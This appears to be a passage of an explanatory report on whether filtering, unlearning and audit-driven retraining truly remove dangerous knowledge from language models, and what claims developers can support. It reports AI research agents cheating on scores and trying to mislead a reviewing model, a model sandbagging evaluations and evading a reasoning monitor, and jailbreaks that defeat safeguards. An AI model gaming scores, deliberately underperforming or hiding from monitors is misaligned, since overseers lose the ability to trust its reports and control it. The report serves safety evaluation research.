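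Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. The computing for the largest model cost between $47 and $79. That excludes the work of finding suitable data, but most data for protein models is public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for such models, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

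### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but tries to confine it to a small set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. In one version, called gradient routing, training on Velstrin documents would change only those weights.

Rathi and Radford suggest that routing may handle missed documents better than filtering does. If a filter misses a Velstrin document, the whole model trains on it. With routing, the set of weights that already handles Velstrin might absorb most of what the model learns from it, even if the document is unlabelled. Maiwald and colleagues add that routing gives a developer two models from one training run. The full version could go to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and the reduced version to everyone else.

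The deletion may not remove all of the knowledge, because the model saw the material in training and some of it may have spread to the other weights. As with unlearning, this has to be tested. Deeb and Roger's retraining test would suit such a model well, since the developer can compare it with the full version.

A developer could also use filtering to make two versions of a model, one with the dangerous knowledge and one without. Rathi and Radford found that most of filtering's effect arises early in training, so the developer could train the filtered model first, then train a copy on the material that was filtered out. They expect this extra training to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker.

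### When the user supplies the text

A model that never learned the Velstrin recipe can still explain it if a user pastes it into the conversation or a search tool finds it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models did well.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the summary, so the two defences cover different weaknesses. But none of the defences withstood retraining combined with the supplied text, and even the models with both could then answer the questions.

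The danger depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, the model adds little, because a person could use the same tool without it. This is convincing when the text contains the answer, but less so when the user has fragments of ten difficult papers and needs help combining them, correcting the mistakes and working out what to do next. The questions did not test that kind of help.

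The same ability has a legitimate use. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could let only approved researchers connect it to a library of sensitive papers.

### What filters miss and models can infer

Suppose 10,000 documents in the training text describe how to make Velstrin. A filter that catches 98% of them leaves 200. With ten times as much text of the same kind, it leaves 2,000. *Deep Ignorance* measured the 98% on labelled test documents, many of them scientific papers or rewritten versions of papers. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how much the filter missed in the training text, and they trained their classifier only on English.

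Rathi and Radford tested how labelling mistakes affect filtering by flipping some labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text, and larger models were better at learning the wanted subjects from what was left. But stricter filtering also reduced performance overall.

A model can learn from only a few examples. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that escape a filter, so filtering could become less effective once models pass a certain size.

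Some evidence suggests that models can't easily infer what was left out of their training data from related material. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some groups of viral proteins, performance fell mostly on those groups. The models seemed to need examples from a group itself to do well on it. That may not be true of a language model, which can also reason from textbooks.

### From small models to frontier models

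The largest language model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. It was not competitive with other models of its size, let alone today's leading ones. The evidence from small models is mixed.

Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models in both the medical and the protein experiments. Maiwald and colleagues cite Roland and colleagues, who found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. If the trend continued, filtering would put a frontier model even further behind an unfiltered version of itself. The filtered model could still be harmful, because the gap can widen even while both models improve.

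The findings on how much retraining restores the knowledge are less reassuring. Rathi and Radford found that bigger models needed less retraining relative to their original training. In the DETER experiments, document-filtered models needed between 0.10 and 0.13 million tokens at every size, so bigger models did not need more text. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for proteins, but they trained all their models on the same amount of data, while the bigger language models were trained on more text. Nobody can yet extrapolate these results to a model hundreds of times larger with much confidence.

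The choice of topic also matters, because medicine is a large subject with its own vocabulary and examples that researchers can share openly, whereas dangerous knowledge is often a small part of a useful subject. A developer has to decide, for example, where vaccine research ends and weapons research begins. To help label their data, Rathi and Radford also used models far more capable than the ones they trained. A company training the world's most capable model has no better model to use.

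Many developers already filter their training text to some extent. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they checked that it worked. Without those details, an outside tester can infer little about what a model has learned from a claim that its data was filtered. Makers of biological models have been more specific. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

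### What an audit of a filtered model would see

Filtering changes what a model knows but does not teach it to refuse requests. Without refusal training, a filtered model may therefore respond to a request for the Velstrin recipe by making one up. A judge that scores only compliance would then rate it less safe than a model that knows the recipe but refuses to share it.

The answers in Rathi and Radford's experiments make this plausible. Some were obvious nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and a judge that looks for specific, convincing instructions would probably give them low scores. Others were mostly coherent but completely false. A larger filtered model would probably write more of these coherent false answers, because it would be more fluent but still lack the facts. None of these studies ran an automated audit on a model with filtered knowledge, so nobody has measured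 how often a judge would be fooled.

Filtering training data to remove harmful behaviour rather than knowledge can make a model easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. These models were only slightly harder than unfiltered ones to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and examples in the prompt led them to give harmful replies more easily. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for a general willingness to comply with requests.

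A developer can also train a filtered model to refuse. When Rathi and Radford did this with medical questions, the model with replaced tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think a token-filtered model can easily separate familiar words from words it has never learned to use. But it was bad at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily teach it to discuss one and refuse the other.

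After such training, the compliance rate of a model that never learned about Velstrin might fall from 90% to 5%. An auditor would report a large improvement in safety, although the model did not know the recipe before or after the training.

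## Can audit findings be used to train the knowledge out?

An audit doesn't change a model's weights, but a developer can train the model on what the audit found. Such training can greatly reduce how often the model gives harmful answers. Whether it also removes knowledge depends on how the developer uses the audit transcripts, and no published system of this kind seems to have shown that the knowledge was gone afterwards.

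### From transcript to training example

Suppose an audit of 500 conversations gets a model to write out a Velstrin recipe in 12 of them. The developer can use those 12 transcripts in several ways.

| Use of the transcripts | What changes | Whether it reaches the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Write a filter rule that blocks similar requests or answers | A program outside the model | No |
| Train the model to decline the same requests | The model's weights | It targets only the willingness to answer |
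| Put the recipes into a forget set and apply unlearning | The model's weights | Possibly, but the best-tested methods mostly hide knowledge |
| Filter the topic out of the next model's training text | The next model's weights | Yes, as far as the filter works, but the current model keeps the recipe |

The developer then audits again. If the recipe no longer appears in any of 500 conversations, the result looks the same whether the developer added a filter, taught the model to refuse or removed the recipe from the model.

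Another weakness of a forget set made from transcripts is that it contains only what the model wrote. If the model invented the curing temperature in five of the 12 recipes, unlearning will make those five false recipes less likely and may not affect the model's knowledge of the true temperature. The forget set will also miss anything the auditor failed to draw out. A developer who has the real recipe should use that instead, and use the audit to decide which topics need attention.

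### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study in which AI agents ran much of this loop themselves. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool result), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

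Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result and shared the score with all five agents. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They worked from benchmark scores rather than audit transcripts, and they never saw the test questions.

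For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The score for each failure is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. With only two benchmarks, for example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on one and 40% on the other would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving on a single test.

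The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark withheld from the agents. Petri audits of one, three and five turns showed improvement in almost every case. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans worked on. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

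A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 research transcripts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal it in their written reasoning. It warns that future models may not do so.

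### What the study tested on jailbreaks

Resistance to jailbreaks was one of the ten goals, and the best method closed 67% of the gap for the small model Phi-4-mini. The benchmarks disguised harmful requests in three ways. The withheld benchmark was StrongREJECT, whose judge accepts most answers that are convincing but wrong. In the Petri audits, the judge scored a clear refusal 1 and concrete, usable help 8 to 10. All of these tests score the model's output.

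The agents' methods against jailbreaks combined fine-tuning on safe behaviour with edits to the "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity linked to declining requests. Both target the model's willingness to answer. Across all ten failures, 19% of the proposed methods also included a term that made unwanted text less likely, as some unlearning methods do, so some of the training may have disturbed stored knowledge. But the researchers did not test whether harmful knowledge remained. They did not retrain the models to recover it, read their internal activity or ask them questions from WMDP.

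The study checked whether models kept their general abilities, using 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 tests of following instructions. These checks could detect only large losses, because a method usually passed unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, jailbreaks among them.

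Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that public benchmarks or auditing tools can measure, and describe those measurements as proxies for behavior in real use. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They contrast their ten failures with problems where success is much harder to judge, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows but doesn't say. A developer who claims to have removed the Velstrin recipe has to solve a version of that problem.

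### When the audit becomes the target

In another experiment, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but not invent training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

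In the main study, Petri was an independent test at the end, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence that the model would behave well in a different audit.

Chen and colleagues used a similar set-up on two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, and every version they submitted went through 548 audit conversations. The ten scores included "harmful uplift", the one most closely related to dangerous knowledge. The researchers rejected any version that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original model.

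For GLM-4-32B, the best accepted version closed 9.4% of the gap on harmful uplift. The version with the highest overall score closed 43.2%, but the researchers rejected it for excessive refusal. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. Removing only harmful knowledge should not make the model refuse harmless requests, so a large part of the available improvement probably came from making it refuse more often.

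### SafeLLM

Some systems send the harmful answers they detect straight to unlearning. One is SafeLLM, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, describe as achieving "targeted and irreversible forgetting". It works in three stages:

1. A classifier and the model itself both rate how harmful an answer is. If the combined rating is above a threshold, the answer goes to the next stage.
2. The system finds the word that contributed most to the harmful answer, and the layers of the network that did most to produce it.
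3. It changes the weights in those layers so that they no longer produce the word in that context.

The change Δ to a layer's weights W is the one that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖², subject to ‖ΔC‖ ≤ θ‖C‖

Here K is the layer's input when the model is about to write the harmful word, V is the output the system wants instead, and C is the layer's input on harmless text. The setting θ limits how much the change may affect harmless text. A higher θ loosens that limit, which suppresses more harmful answers but does more damage. On Vicuna-7B, raising θ from 0.2 to 0.5 cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 3.1% to 1.3%, but also cut the model's win rate on a general test of chat quality from 68.8% to 45.8%.

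On questions not used in training, SafeLLM reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Vicuna from 79.7% to 6.2%. Three other unlearning methods did nearly as well, at 6.5% to 8.7%. The paper presents SafeLLM as consistently the best of the four, but in its results for Llama 2 on the same questions, one of the other methods did better, with a rate of 6.9% compared with 7.9% for SafeLLM.

The evidence for forgetting comes from further jailbreak tests and from perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. A perplexity of 17 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing between 17 equally likely ones. For harmful answers, Vicuna's perplexity rose from about 17 to about 22,000,000. The model became extremely unlikely to write those answers, but its weights could still hold the information those answers contain, as with the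 model that always gives the wrong year for the WHO's founding.

Li, Wu and colleagues did not retrain the model or examine its weights for remaining knowledge, so their results don't support the word "irreversible". In their examples, the repaired model apologizes and refuses when given a harmful request, much as a refusal-trained model would.

### Does unlearning spread to related knowledge?

An audit finds only some of a model's harmful answers. Training on those would be much more useful if it also removed the others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report this in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* and call it the ripple effect. They trained models on 100 harmful questions, without any jailbreaks, and tested them on 100 different ones. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B. PAIR is an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request. The last column comes from 250 harmless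 requests that sound alarming.

| Training | Success of hand-written jailbreaks | Success of PAIR | Perplexity of harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 67.8% | 80% | 1.7 | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 54.3% | 69% | 1.7 | 4.4% |
| DPO, at its stronger setting | 0.2% | 14% | 855,000 | 35.6% |
| RMU | 0.5% | 9% | 33,700 | 11.6% |
| Circuit breaking | 3.9% | 7% | 1.8 million | 5.2% |
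| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 15% | 589,000 | 29.6% |

Unlearning a few harmful answers clearly made the model less likely to give others. The effect was weaker for harms that don't depend on a definite set of facts, such as persuasive articles based on false claims, and for requests whose harmfulness depends on context.

More frequent refusal can't explain all of this. Circuit breaking worked well even though it made models refuse only slightly more harmless requests than before. It also worked when the tester wrote the opening words of a harmful answer for the model, which often defeats ordinary refusal training. After Safe Unlearning, the models still gave useful answers to 97–99% of 100 harmless questions on related subjects.

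But the results don't show that the knowledge was removed either. Safe Unlearning trains the model to refuse, and without that part of the loss, the models responded to harmful questions with meaningless repetition. DPO, a common refusal-training method, likewise produced few harmful answers and high perplexity. The effects of RMU and circuit breaking also extended to new questions, but brief retraining undid both in other experiments.

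Zhang and colleagues' explanation is also consistent with suppression. They found that the model represents harmful answers on different subjects similarly, and that these answers often share phrases. Unlearning made "Here are some ways to" extremely unlikely at the start of a harmful answer but hardly changed the probability of a similar opening in advice on business etiquette. The model may therefore have learned to stop whenever an answer starts to look harmful, even if the knowledge is still in the model.

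A version of Deeb and Roger's retraining test could help distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the recipes for ten invented glues, and the model also stops giving the recipe for an eleventh, Velstrin. If retraining on the ten recipes brings back Velstrin's arbitrary curing temperature, the unlearning had only suppressed it.

### Training against the auditor

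Repeating the loop with the same auditor can also leave failures that the auditor can't find. Suppose 40 kinds of request bring out the Velstrin recipe, and the auditor can find 30 of them. If training fixes exactly those 30, the next audit will find no failures, even though the other ten kinds of request still bring out the recipe. Running the same auditor again won't help, because it can't find those ten.

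A clean result is also weaker evidence after the training than it would have been before. In the earlier example, a clean result from an audit with 95% power reduced the chance of hidden knowledge from 90% to 31%. If training against the audit lowers its power on this model to 10%, a clean result reduces that chance only from 90% to 89%.

Chen and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they gave agents a single benchmark to improve. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). They then repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each using a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but on the tests they hadn't trained for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

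Models could also score well on the single benchmarks by refusing requests. On StrongREJECT, the methods that the researchers rejected for making models refuse too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the methods they accepted. One method left a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests.

Even with several benchmarks, methods with better scores did not always do better in audits. On deception, the winning method got a Petri score of 5.7, while a mid-ranked method got a safer 5.4 (lower is safer). Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they tested only four methods on each of two failures.

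When an AI agent does the repairs, it may also deliberately exploit the score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact in which agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly. The scores were also often a poor match for the task's purpose.

### What withheld tests can and cannot fix

The usual remedy is to keep some tests out of the loop and use a different auditor for the final check. Chen and colleagues stored their withheld benchmark under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read. A good score on that benchmark is evidence that the training changed the model's behaviour more broadly. A different auditor may find some of the ten remaining ways to get the Velstrin recipe.

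A withheld test loses some of its value each time somebody uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues used their withheld benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to test further, so they relied on Petri to test the chosen method independently. A developer who audits after every round of repairs needs fresh tests for the final check, and should not train on those results and then report the same tests again.

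Different auditors can still miss the same things. If they all test the model only by talking to it, the developer also needs a different kind of test, such as retraining a copy of the model.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents left to do safety research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work, because many of the tasks are hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues consider their own study safer from this problem because benchmarks decide whether a method works. But that doesn't help in judging whether a model still has knowledge that the benchmarks don't measure.

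### Repair without removal

For a company that keeps its weights private, repeated auditing and retraining can be worthwhile even if it removes none of the knowledge. Suppose each attempt to get the Velstrin recipe has a 10% chance of success, and the company blocks an account after 20 suspicious attempts. If the attempts are independent, a user has an 88% chance of getting the recipe before losing the account. If retraining lowers the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the user's overall chance falls to 2%.

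A determined attacker can open more accounts. With 50 accounts and 1,000 attempts, the chance of success goes back up to 63%. But the company can watch for such patterns, and when somebody finds a method that works, it can install a new filter for every user at once while it prepares to add the method to the next round of training.

Automated repair may be cheap enough to repeat often. Chen and colleagues' agents each cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training and testing. The company would have to check after each round that the model hadn't become less useful, since refusing more requests is often the easiest way to improve the score.

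This protection ends if somebody steals the weights, so the company has to keep them secure for as long as the knowledge in them is dangerous, even if the model does well in its latest audit.

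## What may a developer or auditor claim from the results?

The table lists four claims a company might make to users and regulators after several rounds of audits and repairs, and the minimum evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Least evidence | Access needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model refused this request" | The full transcript and the model version | Ordinary conversation | An answer in the transcript, or a log showing that the model wrote an answer and a filter blocked it |
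| "The safeguards resist known bypasses" | A list of the bypasses tried, with the number of attempts and the scoring method | The product as users receive it, with its filters on | One bypass on the list that gets a restricted answer |
| "The model lacks the capability" | A low score from a version that does not refuse, after serious attempts to raise it | A helpful-only version, or weights that the tester may fine-tune | Any prompt, tool or fine-tuning that brings out the capability without teaching it |
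| "The weights no longer contain the knowledge" | The evidence for the previous claim, and retraining that recovers no more than it does in a model that never had the knowledge | A copy of the weights that the tester may retrain, and a model to compare it with | Any method that recovers the knowledge without supplying it |

Most overstated reports have evidence for the claim in one row but make the claim in a lower row. A company can also have good evidence for a lower row and none for the rows above it. For example, a model that no longer knows the recipe may still make one up for anyone who asks, so its developer could not claim that it refuses.

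A claim that a model lacks a capability always depends on how hard the testers tried to find it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document about the model's tests that the company published at release, calls its capability scores a lower bound because better prompts, fine-tuning or longer runs might produce higher ones.

A claim of removal also needs something to compare the model with. Yoon and colleagues suggest judging any claim about unlearning by what it guarantees and which reference model it uses. For unlearning in the classical sense, they write the guarantee as

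Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Θ′ is the model after unlearning, and Θ_R is a model retrained without the forget set. Training runs vary by chance, so L stands for the range of models each procedure could produce. Dist measures how far apart the two ranges are, and τ is the largest difference the developer will accept. The developer can compare the models' behaviour instead of their weights, but has to choose a measure and a tolerance.

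Suppose the measure is the score on four-option questions about Velstrin, and the tolerance is three percentage points. A model retrained without Velstrin documents scores 26%. An unlearned model that scores 27% meets the standard on this measure. A model that refuses every question scores 0%, which many benchmarks would count as perfect forgetting, but it is 26 points below the retrained model. Even a matching score doesn't show that the recipe is gone from the weights, so the last row of the table also requires retraining.

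A benchmark can support different claims depending on how researchers use it. Yoon and colleagues give the example of TOFU, whose designers compare the probabilities that an unlearned model and a retrained one assign to right and wrong answers. Several later studies used TOFU's questions without the retrained model and counted a failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. Those studies can show that a model no longer gives certain answers, but not that it matches a model that never saw the data.

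### Hosted models and published weights

For a hosted model, which users reach only through its developer's servers, it may be enough to show that the Velstrin recipe is very hard to get.

OpenAI makes a similar argument for Astra's biological safeguards. It expects that someone trying to cause severe harm would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer. A fast classifier scans every conversation and passes anything on a sensitive topic to a second model, which can block it. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse more requests from accounts that look risky, or ban those accounts.

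According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks from Claude Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8, and plans to give verified security professionals broader access to Opus 5.5.

These safeguards depend on who is using the model, even when the weights are the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Its refusals are therefore evidence about that configuration and don't prove that the underlying model can't do those tasks.

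OpenAI has measured how much a model's configuration can change its results. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involve showing that a software flaw can be exploited. With Daybreak Blue, an access programme for verified defenders, it completed 92%, so the 2.4% was mostly a result of what OpenAI allowed. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests. OpenAI still means to block many of these, so the low figure is equally poor evidence that the model can't do them.

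Once a developer publishes the weights, its filters and account checks no longer protect the model, so readers can learn little from the first two claims in the table about what people can do with it. The developer needs evidence about capability or removal that remains valid after people fine-tune the model.

Steph Guerra's team at RAND found that the open-weight models it tested had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. This is worrying because safeguards are also cheap and easy to remove, whereas a weak model without safeguards would add little risk. Guerra judges that many capable actors could obtain a highly capable open model and strip its safeguards. She doesn't name the models or give scores and costs in the interview where she describes the study, so her account supports the general conclusion better than any estimate of the size of the risk.

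Guerra also calls open-weight models a central part of the AI ecosystem, because they support open research and let organisations run AI without depending on another company. She would like safeguards that survive tampering but doubts whether anyone can build them. Because any single safeguard can fail, she also recommends defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting misuse early.

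One way to support a claim about an open model is to test the most dangerous version the developer can make. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, 2025). The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas.

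This result supports a claim about capability, although nobody had removed any knowledge. It is also much more relevant to an open release than a count of refusals, because OpenAI's researchers assumed that somebody would train the refusals away. But it shows only what they achieved with the methods of 2025. A developer can't recall published weights when somebody finds a better method, so a careful claim would leave some margin for future improvements.

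Few developers of open-weight models seem to publish evidence suited to this kind of release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and proposes four evaluation practices that account for the extra risks of publishing weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

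### How two system cards separate the claims

The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, report capability tests separately from safeguard tests. Different tests also use different versions of the model, as the Astra card shows.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Version tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, "High" level (meaningful help for a novice with a known threat) | The trained model, with refusals scored both as failures and as successes | Above OpenAI's threshold on three of four tests |
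| Biology, "Critical" level (such as helping an expert develop a new threat) | The trained model and, for most tests, a helpful-only version | Below the threshold on all four tests |
| Jailbreaks of the model | The trained model without its production filters | More robust than earlier OpenAI models |
| Jailbreaks of the product | The model with its safeguards | Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

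Outside testers also had different kinds of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received a pre-release version of Astra, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. It ran its capability tests with the production filters off. Excluding questions it refused, the pre-release version scored 57.8% on a virology troubleshooting test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded.

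SecureBio tested refusals separately, using a version of Astra with safeguards. That version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. A single "safety score" would not have shown that Astra was better than Sol at refusing harmful requests but remained highly capable.

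The four firms that looked for jailbreaks could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. Ordinary users can't see this, so the firms had a better chance of finding weaknesses. However, "no jailbreak that met the criteria" is a narrower claim than "no jailbreak", because a jailbreak counted as severe only if it opened up a range of forbidden behaviour and left the model able to do the tasks well.

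In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model being tested. OpenAI still expects that some universal jailbreaks exist, meaning methods that work on many forbidden requests without changes. Its results can support a claim that such jailbreaks take a lot of computing to find, but not that there are none.

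The UK AI Security Institute also limited its conclusions about Astra. It found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, such as controlling what it writes in its reasoning. But the institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and made no claim about that. It reported that it had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model as an agent.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly separates claims about the model's abilities from claims about its safeguards. The company treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. It bases its judgement about new weapons on persistent weaknesses in the model's work, which are better evidence of inability than refusals would be. Separately, it reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards.

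Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards applied in real use. The model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. This result is cause for concern about the model's own behaviour, but it doesn't show how often malicious users would succeed when the safeguards are in place.

Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 on a simulated influence campaign, as it had done in July for the previous model, Claude Opus 5. It reported that the helpful-only version of Opus 5 was well below the capability needed to run a campaign on its own, and that the fully trained model refused. Testing only the trained model would have shown the refusals but not the lack of capability. The helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was more capable than that of Opus 5, and Anthropic could not have learned this by comparing refusals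 from the two trained models.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, among the evaluators who tested the model before release. To judge how much outside testing supports a claim, readers also need to know which versions of the model the evaluators had and whether its safety filters were on.

### When refusals look like inability

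One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how refusals can change a conclusion. Its 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, cover practical knowledge that people usually pick up in the laboratory. Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%.

These percentages correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so Astra answered 38 correctly, refused about 16 and got six wrong. There are several ways to treat the 16 refusals:

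| How to treat the refused questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count all of them as wrong | 38 of 60 | 63% |
| Assume the model would have guessed | 42 of 60 | 70% |
| Leave them out, as SecureBio does | 38 of 44 | 86% |
| Count all of them as right, as OpenAI does | 54 of 60 | 90% |

The first two methods put Astra below the threshold and the last two put it above. Leaving out the refused questions assumes that the model would have done equally well on them, although they may have been harder or more dangerous than the rest. Counting them all as right gives the highest score the model could have reached if it had answered every question. Testing a helpful-only version would show which estimate is closest, but OpenAI compared the highest one with its threshold. Based on that estimate and the other tests, the company applied the safeguards for its "High" level as a precaution.

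A low score can be convincing even when refusals are generously counted as correct. On another test, which asks models to fix errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with that adjustment. Both scores are below the 54% threshold, so refusals can't explain the shortfall.

They also don't seem to explain the results at the "Critical" level. For example, on a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the trained model scored 0.40 and a new helpful-only version scored 0.35, both well below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary and based it on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

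A helpful-only version can still score misleadingly low if it sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. Under the same instructions, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate wrong answers.

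Although the test doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model sandbagging covertly. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability if the testers have also fine-tuned the model on correct answers, the method that worked best in the sandbagging game.

Testers can at least read the transcripts for signs of underperformance. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of such a check from early 2026. Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, covering two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. This check can catch refusals that would lower a capability score, but it may miss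 a model whose mistakes look genuine, as Cedar's did.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

Suppose a developer applies unlearning to a model, runs an automated audit and gives a separate version without refusal training a multiple-choice test. The audit gets no recipe, and the test score is close to chance. The developer writes:

> After unlearning, the model no longer knows how to make Velstrin.

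The evidence supports something more like this:

> We tested the 1 September 2026 weights of version 2.1 of the model. One automated auditor held 300 conversations of up to 30 turns each with the released version and got no correct recipe. A chemist checked every reply that contained instructions. We then applied the same unlearning to a version without refusal training. That version scored 27% on 200 four-option questions, compared with 25% expected from guessing. We tested only in English, did not give the model parts of the recipe and did not retrain the weights. We do not know whether the weights still contain the recipe.

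The version and date matter because later training or compression could change the result. The statement mentions the second round of unlearning because the two parts of the test used different versions of the model. The chemist's check can catch mistakes made by a judge model. The statement gives no leak rate, because the 300 conversations were not a random sample.

If there is room for only one sentence, the developer could write, "An automated auditor could not get the Velstrin recipe from version 2.1 in 300 conversations, but we did not test whether retraining would recover it." This wording doesn't imply that the recipe has been removed from the model.

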